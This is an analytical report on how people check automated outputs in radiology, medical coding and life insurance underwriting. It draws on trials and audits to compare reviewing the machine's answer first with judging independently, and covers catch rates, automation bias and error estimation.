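Strict machine-first reading is rare in experiments, but a 2024 study of brain scans used it. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery wall that can burst, on MR angiography, which is MRI of the blood vessels. The researchers told them to examine the software's marks before the original images. Each radiologist read 20 examinations twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the examinations contained at least one false mark.

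The radiologists were more suspicious of a harmless spot when the software had marked it. The effect was clear only among the three least experienced, who were in their first year of neuroradiology. With the software, they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for false marks, compared with 9 without it. The three most experienced radiologists recommended 6 with the software and 8 without it.

The software also helped the beginners find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%. For the most experienced group, specificity rose from 88% to 94% and sensitivity per patient fell from 97% to 94%, but with three readers and 20 examinations, these are differences of one or two readings. All three groups read faster, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

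The gain in sensitivity probably overstates the benefit of machine-first reading in a clinic. The researchers did not test how radiologists respond when the software misses an aneurysm, and radiologists who start from the software's marks are most exposed to that error. In the eye-tracking study of mammography, readers found far fewer of the cancers the software had not marked. Many of the aneurysm readers assumed the makers had tuned the program to miss very little and worried little about what it might have missed.

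Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a spot the AI had marked for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's marks would not remove that pressure, because the mark would still be on file when the radiologist signed the report.

### The advice to read first and use the tool second

*AI Is Revolutionizing Health Care. But It Can't Replace Your Doctor* (Doraiswamy and Benioff, TIME, 2025) describes a test of a brain MRI program at Duke University. Some new Alzheimer's drugs can cause swelling or tiny bleeds in the brain, known as amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), so patients who take them need regular scans. The program helped expert radiologists find these subtle changes but often mistook harmless blurs for something dangerous. The Duke team, which included Doraiswamy, concluded that radiologists should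 first read the MRI carefully and then use the tool as a second opinion, "not the other way around".

The study behind this passage is almost certainly *AI-Assisted Detection of Amyloid-related Imaging Abnormalities* (Petrella, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in a neuroradiology journal six weeks before the article. Doraiswamy is one of its four authors. The paper calls AI-assisted detection of these abnormalities (ARIA) a "paradigm shift" that could make treatment safer, but also warns of pitfalls.

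Doraiswamy and Benioff don't name the program, but it may have been icobrain aria. Liseune, Magalhães and colleagues call icobrain aria the first program that the FDA cleared for detecting and grading ARIA (*Assessing the impact of automated assistive automated detection and severity grading software*, 2025). If the program was icobrain aria, the Duke team recommends a stricter order than the clearance requires. A radiologist could follow the recommendation and stay within the clearance by leaving the marks switched off until the end.

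The article mentions no comparison of the two orders, so the advice appears to be an inference from the false alarms. The inference is reasonable but incomplete. A radiologist who has already judged a blur harmless may find it easier to dismiss the software's mark, but still has to decide what to do about it. When readers in the study by Ponsiglione and colleagues revised finished readings in response to software, about half of their changes that crossed the score of 3 were mistakes.

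The main published evidence for icobrain aria comes from a study with a different design. Sixteen radiologists read pairs of scans from 199 patients in trials of the drug aducanumab, once with the program and once without. According to *From Lesion to Decision*, sensitivity rose from 71% to 87% for swelling and from 69% to 79% for bleeding, while specificity stayed at 80% or more. That review calls all 16 readers neuroradiologists, but AuntMinnie's *AI improves accuracy of brain MRI for amyloid abnormality monitoring* reports that only two were. Liseune and colleagues, who work for the program's maker, also describe the readers as radiologists without special expertise in ARIA. This matters because the Duke advice concerns experts. Specialists who already find most small bleeds have less to gain from the program's marks and lose just as much time to false marks.

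### Machine routing in mammography

The largest prospective tests of filters come from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could also see the score and the software's marks, so the software served as both a filter and a simultaneous aid.

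The AI group had 44% fewer readings and more detected cancers, at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the standard group. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm, and screening that finds more can still miss dangerous ones. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

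This result limits how much harm automation bias could have done. If radiologists had overlooked many cancers because the software gave them a low score, we would expect interval cancers to have increased. Some radiologists may still have missed tumours for this reason, but the software's benefits at least made up for those misses.

PRAIM, a German study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, used software both before and after the reading. It covered about 463,000 women at 12 screening sites, where two radiologists read every mammogram. The software tagged mammograms as "normal" if it rated them clearly unsuspicious, and radiologists could see the tag before reading. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, a second feature, called the safety net, showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

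The radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the group read with AI and 5.7 in the other group, and they recalled a slightly smaller share of women in the AI group. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses among roughly 260,000 women in the AI group, or about 0.8 per 1,000. The second radiologist would have found some of these anyway, but much of the gain seems to have come from the safety net, which acts after the radiologist has answered.

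PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI display, and the "normal" tag could influence that choice. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, which is less reliable than random assignment. They also did not evaluate the tag and the safety net separately, so the study can't show whether the tag made radiologists less careful with tagged mammograms.

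### What carries over to MRI

PRAIM's safety net would be easy to adapt to MRI. A department could have the radiologist finish the report first and have the software raise an alert only when its result differs strongly. That would avoid most of the second looks that radiologists had to take in the study by Chen and colleagues, where the software's result matched theirs on 70% of scans. But radiologists would still have to take the alerts seriously, and the prostate studies suggest that they often don't. PRAIM's alerts were also rare, at about 1.5% of examinations in the AI group. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the software contradicted the radiologists on 30% of scans, and a radiologist who sees that many disagreements will probably stop reconsidering each one.

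The results for filters transfer less well, because disease is much more common among people who have a diagnostic MRI. Suppose software finds 95% of cancers and correctly clears 60% of healthy people, both in breast screening and in prostate MRI. In breast screening, with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, about 1 in 2,000 of the women it clears would have cancer. Among men having a prostate MRI, with 300 significant cancers per 1,000, about 1 in 29 of the men it clears would have a significant cancer.

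The number of readers differs too. The mammography studies, MASAI and PRAIM, took place in programmes where two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and at least one still did in the AI groups. In many hospitals, only one radiologist reads an MRI scan. Removing that radiologist would leave no human reader, which neither study tested.

*Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* reports that radiology workload fell by 32% with a decision aid in 1,978 consecutive prostate examinations, and that the software's AUROC was 0.92. Both figures are encouraging, but neither shows how many men had an undetected cancer that a radiologist would have found.

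A prostate filter can be acceptable without being perfect, because radiologists miss cancers too. In the experiment by Twilt and colleagues, 3% of the men whom readers cleared with the software's help had significant cancer, about the same as the 1 in 29 in the invented example. A department could compare a filter with its own radiologists before letting the filter clear anyone. The department would need biopsies or years of follow-up for the men with clear scans, as MASAI had for its women, because a missed tumour may not show up until long after the scan.

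## Medical coding: checking a suggested code or coding afresh

A checker's mistakes should be easier to measure in medical coding than in MRI reading, because a second coder can work from the same documents, whereas confirming an MRI reading may take a biopsy or years of follow-up. But some of the most detailed measurements date from the 1970s and involved people checking codes that other people had entered. Trials of software that suggests codes have focused on speed and overall accuracy.

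### From the clinical note to the claim

Software that suggests codes for coders to review before the claim goes to the insurer is already widely used, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office briefing. Newer tools may assign the codes on their own, which could make coders faster or replace them.

The 78-year-old woman with pneumonia should get codes for pneumonia and heart failure but not for sepsis. Suppose her summary mentions the heart failure only near the end, in her medical history.

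With *suggested codes*, the coder opens the summary and sees a list of codes beside it, in this example pneumonia and sepsis. A coder who looks up the passage about sepsis will see that the doctors ruled it out and delete the code. Heart failure is missing from the list, so it will be added only if the coder reads as far as the medical history. The coder then confirms the list, another program converts the codes into a payment group, and the hospital sends the claim.

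With *automatic coding*, the software gives each code a confidence score and the hospital sets a cut-off, say 90%. If pneumonia scores 98% and sepsis 95%, the claim goes out with both codes and no coder sees the chart. If sepsis scores only 70%, the chart goes to a coder. The coder is then in much the same position as with suggested codes, but also knows that the software gave at least one code a low score.

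The chart might not go to a coder in either case, even though heart failure is missing from it. Such software scores thousands of codes and gives nearly all of them a score close to zero, so a low score usually means the code doesn't apply. With heart failure scored at 30%, a coder would see the chart only if the hospital also held back charts on which a rejected code had scored fairly high.

### Checking with and without the first answer in view

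A coder who works from a list of suggestions is doing dependent verification, which means checking codes while able to see them. In independent verification, a second coder assigns codes without seeing the first set, and someone then compares the two. Statistical agencies compared these methods long before software suggested codes, but the codes being checked came from people. Coders may treat a program's list differently from a colleague's work, so the results apply to software only by analogy.

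The agencies found that dependent verifiers let many errors through. In experiments by Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (*Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, 2012), coders who checked existing codes missed at least half of the errors. Kenneth Harris, who worked at the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which compiles US death statistics, reports similar results in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*. In some studies, dependent verifiers agreed with wrong codes as much as 70% of the time, but they almost never changed a right code to a wrong one. Harris adds that dependent verification works better for simple facts such as age and sex than for medical codes, which require training and judgement.

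### The cause-of-death study

NCHS tested the methods on its own coders. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, took 30 of the 472 batches of death certificates that the agency had processed between July 1974 and March 1975. They sampled 10% of each batch, for a total of 8,973 certificates. Doctors had listed the conditions that led to each death, and coders had assigned a code to each condition. George Minton, a retired Census Bureau statistician who had published a 1969 paper on inspectors' errors, reviewed the report.

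Six people coded each certificate. After the original coder, two others coded it independently as part of the agency's routine checks. For the study, a fourth coder then checked the original codes. Two experts coded the certificate again, one with access to earlier coders' work and one without. Harris and French used the second expert's codes as the right answers, after correcting for her mistakes.

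The original coders had made 1,180 errors, or 4.27% of their codes. The dependent verifiers caught 811 of these (69%) and missed 369. They also marked 357 correct codes as wrong. The misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, so the verifiers reported an error rate of 4.24%. A hospital that judged its verifiers only by the error rate they reported would not notice the misses or the false alarms.

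By the measures used for machine answers, the verifiers had a catch rate of 69% and a false override rate of about 1.3%. The ratio of the first to the second is about 51, more than twice the 22 they needed to remove more errors than they added. If they had corrected every wrong code they caught and replaced every correct code they marked as wrong with an incorrect one, the errors would have fallen from 1,180 to 726. The real effect could be smaller, because verifiers may replace a wrong code with another wrong code. It could also be larger, because the experts accepted more than one code for some conditions, so in some of the 357 false alarms the verifiers may have replaced one acceptable code with another.

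These verifiers were probably stricter than usual, because they were among the unit's best coders and knew that researchers would analyse their work. When NCHS had used dependent verification for its 1973 data, hardly anyone reviewed the verifiers, and they competed for cash awards based on how much work they completed. They had to retype a record only if they changed it, so they could finish a batch fastest by agreeing with the existing codes. Harris and French cite earlier studies in which dependent verifiers missed between 30% and 70% of errors and introduced very few new ones.

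The agency's own figures also suggest this. The coders' measured error rate was 2.5% for 1973 under dependent verification and 3.2% for 1974 under independent verification, although the staff and the instructions had hardly changed.

In several of the radiology experiments described earlier, readers rejected so many correct answers that they would have done better to accept every answer. In medical coding, ordinary dependent verifiers rarely replace a correct code with a wrong one, so their check nearly always helps, but it leaves a third or more of the errors in place.

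Coders who distrust software might reject correct suggestions from it that they would accept from a colleague. There is some evidence that people differ in how a computer's suggestions affect them, though it comes from education research, where "coding" means sorting students' written answers into categories. *Quantifying cognitive bias in educational researchers* (Bierema, Hoskinson and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' judgements with and without access to a computer's predicted categories. Seeing the predictions biased the experts even though they knew this could happen, and the size and direction of the bias varied between experts. A hospital may therefore need to measure this bias in each of its coders instead of relying on an average.

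### Errors that survive independent coding

Harris and French also tested a method in which two people code independently and an expert settles the differences. The original coder and the second coder agreed on 25,897 of 27,952 comparisons, leaving 2,055 for the expert. She attributed 852 errors to the original coder, an error rate of 3.05%, compared with the true rate of 4.27%. So even if all 852 were real, the method missed almost 30% of the errors. Sometimes both coders had entered the same wrong code, so there was no disagreement to settle, and the expert may also have wrongly sided with the original coder.

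That is close to the share of errors the dependent verifiers missed, so coding afresh was not clearly better at finding errors in this study. But the dependent verifiers worked under unusually favourable conditions, and the expert had to settle only 7% of the codes.

A third coder was of limited help in settling disagreements. Harris reports that when all three coders independently gave the same code, it was right 98.5% of the time. When two agreed against one, the majority was right just under 80% of the time. Partly for this reason, NCHS dropped the third coder in 1982. This change and smaller samples together cut the staff time spent measuring quality by 75%.

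Software could replace the second coder, with a senior coder settling the differences. The hospital would lose any time its coders save by starting from suggestions, but would not have to pay a second person to code each stay.

How practical it is to have a senior coder review disagreements depends on how often the software and the coder differ. *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* (Lu, Liou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 2,632 stays from early 2023 at a hospital in Kaohsiung. The software's diagnosis codes fully matched the coder's in 437 stays, or 17%, so a senior coder would have had to review five stays out of six. Comparing only the main diagnosis would have meant fewer reviews, but that diagnosis was missing from the software's codes in about a third of stays.

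Even these figures may overstate the software's accuracy, because the coders verified its codes and the researchers re-examined only the stays where the two differed. If a coder accepted a wrong code, the comparison counted it as correct. NCHS had a similar problem when it scored its experts. All six appeared more accurate when they could see other coders' work, but Harris and French counted an expert as wrong when most other coders disagreed with her, so agreeing with those coders raised her score whether or not they were right. To measure how accurately software assigns codes, a hospital needs reference answers from people who have not seen the software's suggestions.

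### Trials of software that suggests codes

Norwegian researchers ran a randomised trial of Easy-ICD, a program that suggests codes for Swedish discharge summaries. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, by Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, reports results from 15 people, most with more than five years' coding experience. Each coded ten long notes and ten short ones, 300 notes in all. A senior Swedish coder had prepared the reference answers.

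The program suggested five to seven codes per note, and the coder chose one or more of them. The notes came from a gastrointestinal department, and the program covered only digestive diseases. One group coded the long notes by hand and the short ones with the program, while the other group did the reverse.

| | By hand | With Easy-ICD |
|---|---|---|
| Long notes, median time | 270 seconds (group 1) | 121.5 seconds (group 2) |
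| Short notes, median time | 101.5 seconds (group 2) | 119 seconds (group 1) |
| Long notes, accuracy | 62% (56 of 90) | 67% (40 of 60) |
| Short notes, accuracy | 60% (36 of 60) | 70% (63 of 90) |

Chomutare and colleagues estimate that the program saved 123 seconds on long notes, or 46% of the median time by hand. On short notes, the coders were slightly slower with the program, but that difference could be due to chance, as could both differences in accuracy.

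The time saving is less certain than it looks. The notes were in Swedish, and six of the nine people in group 1 were Norwegian, compared with one of the six in group 2. Group 2 was faster on both sets of notes, including the short ones that it coded by hand. If the program saves the same proportion of time on notes of any length, the four medians imply that it saved about 27% and that group 2 was already about 38% faster than group 1. Chomutare and colleagues conclude instead that the program is more useful for long notes, which could also be true because nobody coded long notes both ways. The analysis also treated ten notes coded by one person as ten independent observations, which overstates the certainty of a result from only 15 people.

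An earlier study in Taiwan found the opposite combination, better coding with no time saved. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked eight hospital coders to work first without the researchers' program and later, on different cases, with its predicted codes. They measured coding accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of entered codes that are correct (precision) with the share of correct codes that the coder entered (recall). For the woman with pneumonia, a coder who entered pneumonia and sepsis would score 0.5, because precision and recall would both be one half.

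When the coders used the program, their median score rose from 0.832 to 0.922, and their median time stayed at about 5 minutes 40 seconds. Six of the eight coders improved and two got slightly worse. The scores rose although the program itself had scored only 0.715 for diagnosis codes on records from the hospital where it was trained. The coders may have recognised correct codes on its list that they would not have thought of themselves. But they always used the program second, and on only five cases per group compared with ten before, so practice or easier cases could account for some of the gain. The coders said a case normally took them 20 to 40 minutes, which suggests the test cases were simple.

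Neither trial reports what coders did when the software was wrong. Easy-ICD's logs recorded whether people accepted, modified or ignored each suggestion, but the published results do not include those records. The trial's protocol, *Improving Quality of ICD-10 Coding Using AI*, lists accuracy, time and usability as the main outcomes.

For a program that offers several codes, the most useful test would compare notes whose list contained the right code with notes whose list did not. If the right code was missing and coders using the program did worse than coders working by hand, the list would be misleading them. An average across all the notes can hide this. The nearest evidence on wrong suggestions is still the experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which online workers checked company figures.

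### Why missing codes are harder to catch

When software wrongly suggests a code, such as one for sepsis, the coder can check the summary for that condition. When the software omits a code, such as one for heart failure, the coder has to read the whole record and decide whether each condition needs a code, which is nearly the same work as coding afresh. If suggestions save time by letting coders read less of the record, coders may miss codes that the software omitted.

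A single phrase can require another code. In an example summary from the Kaohsiung hospital, the impression on admission is sepsis with an abscess at the back of the abdomen. The discharge diagnosis repeats this and adds that the cause was an infected surgical wound, so the coder should also record a complication of surgery. Someone who had read only the admission impression would think a list with codes for sepsis and an abscess was complete.

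The Kaohsiung program had a recall of 82% and a precision of 55%, so for every 100 codes that belonged on the records, it found 82, missed 18 and added about 67 wrong ones. Suppose that coders then delete 90% of the wrong codes but add only half of the missing ones. About 7 wrong codes and 9 missing ones remain. Missing codes are now the more common error, although the program's output had far fewer of them than wrong codes. These review rates are invented, but a hospital could measure both.

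A longer list reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. The 20 highest-ranked codes from the program developed by Chen and colleagues included 87% of the diagnosis codes that the hospital's coders had assigned. Most of the suggestions were wrong, yet the list still missed the other 13%. When a coder clicks on a suggested code, the program can highlight the words that support it, but coders can't use this feature for a code that isn't listed.

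Survey workers do a similar task when they walk through a neighbourhood to update a list of homes. In experiments by Lyberg and colleagues, workers who started from an incomplete list added only 81% of the missing homes. A building is easier to see than a diagnosis in the middle of a long record, so coders might well do worse. A hospital could test this by removing correct codes from some suggestion lists and counting how many the coders put back. It would have to restore any codes they missed before billing.

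### How far automatic coding has come

There is little evidence on coding without a human check, and GAO notes that few independent studies have tested how accurate these tools are. It cites one developer's claim that its software coded with more than 95% accuracy at a five-hospital health system, and that the emergency departments there saved more than $1 million a year in coding costs.

An accuracy figure such as 95% also means little unless the vendor explains what it counts. Suppose each stay has ten codes and 95% of individual codes are right. If the errors are independent, only about 60% of stays will have every code right. If errors cluster in complicated stays, more stays will be free of errors, but the complicated ones will have several each.

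*Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential*, a summary from the American Hospital Association, describes a 2024 study of general-purpose language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. None reproduced even half of the codes that human coders had assigned, in a set of more than 27,000 unique codes. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the result is weak evidence about current software. The study also measured agreement with the original coders, who make mistakes too.

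Some hospitals now also use AI scribes, which record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note that the coder or coding program later reads. If the draft leaves out a diagnosis and the doctor does not notice, coding afresh from that note will not recover it. GAO points out that some scribes don't keep the recording or transcript, so the hospital may be unable to check the note against what the patient said.

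For charts that go straight to the insurer, the catch rate is zero. The hospital can still measure the errors by having coders review a random sample, as NCHS did with its batches. But this audit can fail badly if the coders see the software's codes. In Harris's calculation for one NCHS sampling plan, a batch with 14% of its codes wrong has about a 5% chance of passing inspection if the verifier catches every error, but 71% if the verifier misses half. A hospital whose coders miss half the software's errors could therefore keep using a program it should have switched off. Coding the sample afresh avoids this, and the extra cost is modest if the sample is small.

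### Payment and Medicare's audits

Not every coding error changes the payment. Lu and colleagues explain that in Taiwan's system, the main diagnosis determines the broad disease category, and secondary diagnoses affect only the payment group within that category. Similarly, in the death statistics, 4.27% of the codes for individual conditions were wrong, but only 2.21% of the underlying causes of death were, because many errors concerned conditions that didn't affect the underlying cause. A hospital that counts all coding errors equally may spend much of its checking time on errors that don't change the bill.

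Among the errors that do change the bill, omitted codes cost the hospital money, so it has a reason to look for them. But it keeps the money from a wrongly added code unless an auditor notices. Suppose the extra code is worth $5,000 and auditors check one stay in 20. On average, the hospital breaks even only if getting caught costs it $100,000. This can influence coding even if the hospital doesn't intend to overcharge. If managers ask coders to search for missed diagnoses that raise the payment, but not to search as hard for unsupported ones, the remaining errors will tend to favour the hospital.

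Software could strengthen this tendency. GAO warns that AI scribes and coding tools could raise health spending by recording more diagnoses and services. Some of the additional codes will be correct and will be ones that busy clinicians and coders used to miss, so a rise in payments doesn't prove that the software is wrong. An auditor has to compare the codes with the records to find out which are correct, and the hospital should report wrongly added and wrongly omitted codes separately.

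Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover Medicare patients, and the government pays them more for members whose diagnoses predict higher costs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, audits insurers by checking submitted diagnoses against medical records. In May 2025, CMS announced that it would use software to flag unsupported diagnoses and expand its team of coders from 40 to about 2,000 to verify the flagged diagnoses by hand.

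This plan combines routing with dependent verification. A coder who examines a flagged diagnosis already knows the software's answer and may agree too readily that the record does not support the diagnosis. If coders look only at flagged diagnoses, they will also miss any unsupported diagnosis that the software did not flag. CMS could measure both errors by giving coders a mixture of flagged and unflagged diagnoses without telling them which were flagged.

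## Insurance applications: automatic acceptance, referral and blind audit

When a life insurer's software accepts an applicant without an underwriter's review, nobody corrects its mistakes, just as nobody corrects a hospital claim that bypasses the coders. Deaths seldom reveal these mistakes either, so many insurers recheck a random sample of these applicants and compare the results with the software's decisions. The samples give a fair idea of how often the software is wrong, but much less information about how well underwriters correct it when they see its answer.

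### From the application form to a decision

Full underwriting of a life insurance application usually involves blood and urine tests and a physical examination. Accelerated underwriting waives these for applicants who look healthy enough without them. Klein and Li (2023), in *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report*, surveyed 24 insurers with such programmes for the Society of Actuaries Research Institute. For the 46-year-old man who takes tablets for high blood pressure, the process would go roughly like this:

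1. He fills in an electronic application, and software checks that his age and the amount of cover fall within the programme's limits. The most common upper limits in the survey were age 60 and $1 million.
2. The software retrieves his prescription history, his driving record and any entry at MIB, an organisation through which insurers share information from earlier applications. Some insurers also retrieve medical claims, electronic health records or credit data.
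3. Rules and a risk score produce two answers: whether he needs the tests, and which risk class he belongs in. Half of the insurers used a single algorithm for both.
4. The software accepts him at that class, refers him to an underwriter or proposes to decline him.

The insurers expected to waive the tests for an average of 46% of eligible policies in 2022, but an underwriter may still review these accelerated applications. Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting trends*, a survey of 27 American insurers by a company that insures insurers, found that in 2024 an average of 11% went through the accelerated route with no underwriter involved. The insurers predicted, on average, that 49% of their life business would need no underwriter by 2030. That would be a sharp change, because the overall rate of acceleration had barely moved since 2020.

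A proposed decline needs a different check from an acceptance. An insurer may eventually learn of a wrong acceptance through an early claim, but applicants it wrongly declines go elsewhere and never make a claim with it. Some programmes have no full-underwriting route and automatically decline anyone who fails their requirements. To estimate how many of these people it should have accepted, an insurer would have to send a random sample of their applications to underwriters without telling them the software's decision.

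### What a referred underwriter sees

An underwriter who opens a fresh file has the application and whatever evidence has arrived, and must decide what else to request and which class to assign. For a referred file, the software has already gathered the data. It can also show the underwriter why the applicant failed to qualify for the fast route, which 20 of the 24 insurers recorded, and it may show a score or a proposed class.

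Suppose the software refers the man because his prescriptions suggest poorly controlled blood pressure. The underwriter knows where to look, which saves time. But the reason for referral, like a mark on a scan, may draw attention away from everything else. An underwriter who settles the blood pressure question might miss a family history of early heart disease.

The reason for referral doesn't by itself determine the risk class, so it works more like a triage flag than a finished answer. If the screen also shows "standard rate", the review is AI-first.

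Referral doesn't always send the applicant back for tests. Thirteen of the insurers had what Klein and Li call a hybrid version of their main programme, in which an underwriter generally obtains a doctor's statement or an electronic health record and decides whether it is enough to make an offer without blood tests. Because the underwriter has information the software lacked, there is more reason to expect an improvement than from a second look at the same data.

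### Random holdouts and post-issue audits

A random holdout is an applicant who qualifies for the fast route but whom the insurer puts through full underwriting anyway. In a post-issue audit, the insurer reassesses the risk after the policy has started, using more information, usually from the applicant's doctor. In the survey, insurers expected to hold out an average of 4% of eligible applications in 2022 and audit 6%, although some did neither.

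Munich Re's *Random holdouts*, a 2026 paper on the Canadian market, argues that holdouts are for measuring errors, not catching them. An insurer that holds out 5% of applicants leaves the other 95% unchecked. Holdouts may still prevent some errors, because applicants who know they might face a blood test have more reason to tell the truth. Insurers call this the sentinel effect. The paper recommends choosing holdouts only from applicants the software would have accepted, after all its rules have run. Otherwise, the sample includes people an underwriter would have examined anyway.

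Insurers need these checks because they have few deaths to study. One insurer in Klein and Li's survey reported only 14 deaths in the period, and another had received fewer than 10 claims since its programme began.

Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, pooled Munich Re's data on more than 33,000 randomly checked cases from 30 programmes. The second assessment gave the same risk class as the first in 81% of them. A follow-up, Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*, separates the two kinds of check. Mortality slippage is the extra mortality insurers expect because some applicants received the wrong class. The table compares the follow-up's figures with the survey's averages for 2021, the last full year of actual results.

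| | Random holdouts | Post-issue audits |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, Klein and Li | 73% | 82% |
| Software's class too favourable, Klein and Li | 18% | 15% |
| Software's class too harsh, Klein and Li | 9% | 3% |
| Estimated slippage, Klein and Li | 17% | 11% |
| Same class, Munich Re | 77% | 86% |
| Estimated slippage, Seeman and Herzog | 12% | 15% |

Both sources found more agreement in audits than in holdouts, but they differ on whether audits or holdouts imply more slippage. Klein and Li received 2021 audit results from only nine insurers, so their figure could easily reflect which companies replied.

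### Estimating errors in files that nobody reviewed

Suppose the software would accept 20,000 applicants in a year without an underwriter. The insurer picks 1,000 of them at random for full underwriting and accepts the other 19,000. If the holdouts match the survey's averages for 2021, the calculation looks like this:

| Result of full underwriting | Holdouts | Estimate for the other 19,000 | Assumed mortality, relative to the software's class | Effect on average mortality |
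|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better class | 90 | 1,710 | 75% | −2.25 points |
| Same class | 730 | 13,870 | 100% | 0 |
| Up to two classes worse | 110 | 2,090 | 125% | +2.75 points |
| More than two classes worse | 30 | 570 | 200% | +3 points |
| Undisclosed smoker | 20 | 380 | 200% | +2 points |
| Decline or postpone | 20 | 380 | 600% | +10 points |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | | +15.5 points |

Because the insurer chose the holdouts at random, the other 19,000 should contain about the same mix, with about 3,420 in too favourable a class and about 1,710 paying too much. The insurer doesn't know who these people are.

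The assumed mortality figures come from Klein and Li, who based them on experience and judgement. They estimated slippage for 2021 at 17%, and the difference from 15.5% is probably due to rounding in the published averages. Almost two-thirds of the slippage comes from the 2% of applicants whom the insurer should have declined or postponed. If mortality in this group were four times the expected level instead of six, total slippage would fall to 11.5%. Holt (2022) explains in *Confusing the Matrix* that this multiple is so uncertain because insurers don't usually have mortality data on people they declined. He suggests starting from the worst risk that the company would still insure and adjusting for its reasons for declining applicants.

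The precision of the estimate also depends on the sample size. With 20 such cases among 1,000 holdouts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%, or about 250 to 580 of the 19,000 people. With 2 cases among 100 holdouts, it would run from about 0.6% to 7%. Munich Re's Canadian paper recommends several hundred to a thousand holdouts a year, which a small insurer may struggle to reach.

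Some insurers hold out a larger share of older applicants and bigger policies, where a mistake costs more. They must then calculate the error rate separately for each group and weight it by the number of people the software accepted in that group. The Actuary's *Accelerated Underwriting Analysis* reports that slippage among holdouts is highest from age 40 upwards, so an unweighted average over a sample with too many older people would probably be too high.

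Withdrawals, by contrast, can make the estimate too low. Seeman and Herzog cite an average withdrawal rate of 10% among applicants selected as holdouts, and someone who has hidden an illness has more reason to leave. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 withdraw, and full underwriting finds 18 people to decline among the remaining 900. The rate still appears to be 2%. But if 10 of those who left also deserved a decline, the true rate was 2.8%. The other 19,000 never faced a blood test, so people with something to hide had no reason to leave that group, and the estimated number who should have been declined rises from 380 to 532.

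An insurer can avoid withdrawals by applying the new rules to old applications that its underwriters have already decided. Risk Management's *Thoughts on How an Actuarial Control Cycle can Apply to Accelerated Underwriting* (2019) describes such retrospective studies as a way to set a programme's first assumptions. But the earlier applicants probably expected tests when they filled in their forms, so they may have been more honest than applicants who expect none.

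### Does the auditor know the software's answer?

Holdouts reveal about nine times as many cases in which the software was too harsh as post-issue audits do. Munich Re's follow-up suggests this is because insurers typically design audits to look for misrepresentation or other reasons to worsen an applicant's class, whereas an underwriter who fully underwrites a holdout has to assign a class. An auditor who starts with an issued policy and looks for serious problems is doing dependent verification, and may leave small errors uncorrected, as the checkers of death certificates did.

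Holdouts and audits also differ in their evidence. Doctors' records often lack a recent cholesterol result, for example, and holdouts reveal cholesterol problems at twice the rate audits do. Records are better at revealing undisclosed illness and substance use. So the higher agreement in audits could come from the auditor's task, the evidence, or both.

Holt wants auditors to underwrite the case again using everything in the doctor's statement, because an audit that looks only for misrepresentation can't establish the right class. Seeman and Herzog similarly recommend having an experienced underwriter treat the file as new business. Neither article recommends hiding the software's class from that underwriter. For holdouts, the insurer could easily do this by removing the class and mixing the files with applications already going through full underwriting. The underwriter would then work independently,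 like a second coder who hasn't seen the first set of codes.

An insurer could measure the effect of seeing the software's class by hiding it in a random half of audit files and showing it in the other half. If auditors agreed with the software more often when they saw its class, the difference would be a direct estimate of its influence on underwriters. These surveys and pooled audits don't include this comparison, or one between underwriters who answered first and those who saw the software's answer first.

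### Missing evidence and disagreement between underwriters

Many of the errors that holdouts reveal have little to do with the order of review. Among more than 1,400 confirmed tobacco users in the data analysed by Seeman and Herzog, 40% had not disclosed their habit. Insurance laboratories find them by testing for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. If the man with high blood pressure smokes and says that he doesn't, an underwriter who has only his application and prescription history will probably put him in the same non-smoker class as the software does, even if the underwriter reads the file first.

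The applicant's build (height and weight) was the most common reason for a wrong class, though it seldom caused a serious error. More evidence would help with both problems. In another Munich Re study, underwriters reassessed more than 800 files after receiving electronic health records. In 4% of cases they declined an applicant who would previously have received an offer, and in another 8% they referred one. The records also raised the share of cases that insurers could decide without traditional tests from 68% to 79%, because they settled many uncertain cases. Munich Re sells its expertise in such tools, so insurers should repeat the test on their own files.

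The comparison also treats the underwriter's class as the right answer, although underwriters disagree with one another. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an audit at an insurance company in which underwriters separately priced the same cases. The median difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, whereas executives had expected about 10%. With a 55% difference, one underwriter might ask for $7,250 and the other for $12,750.

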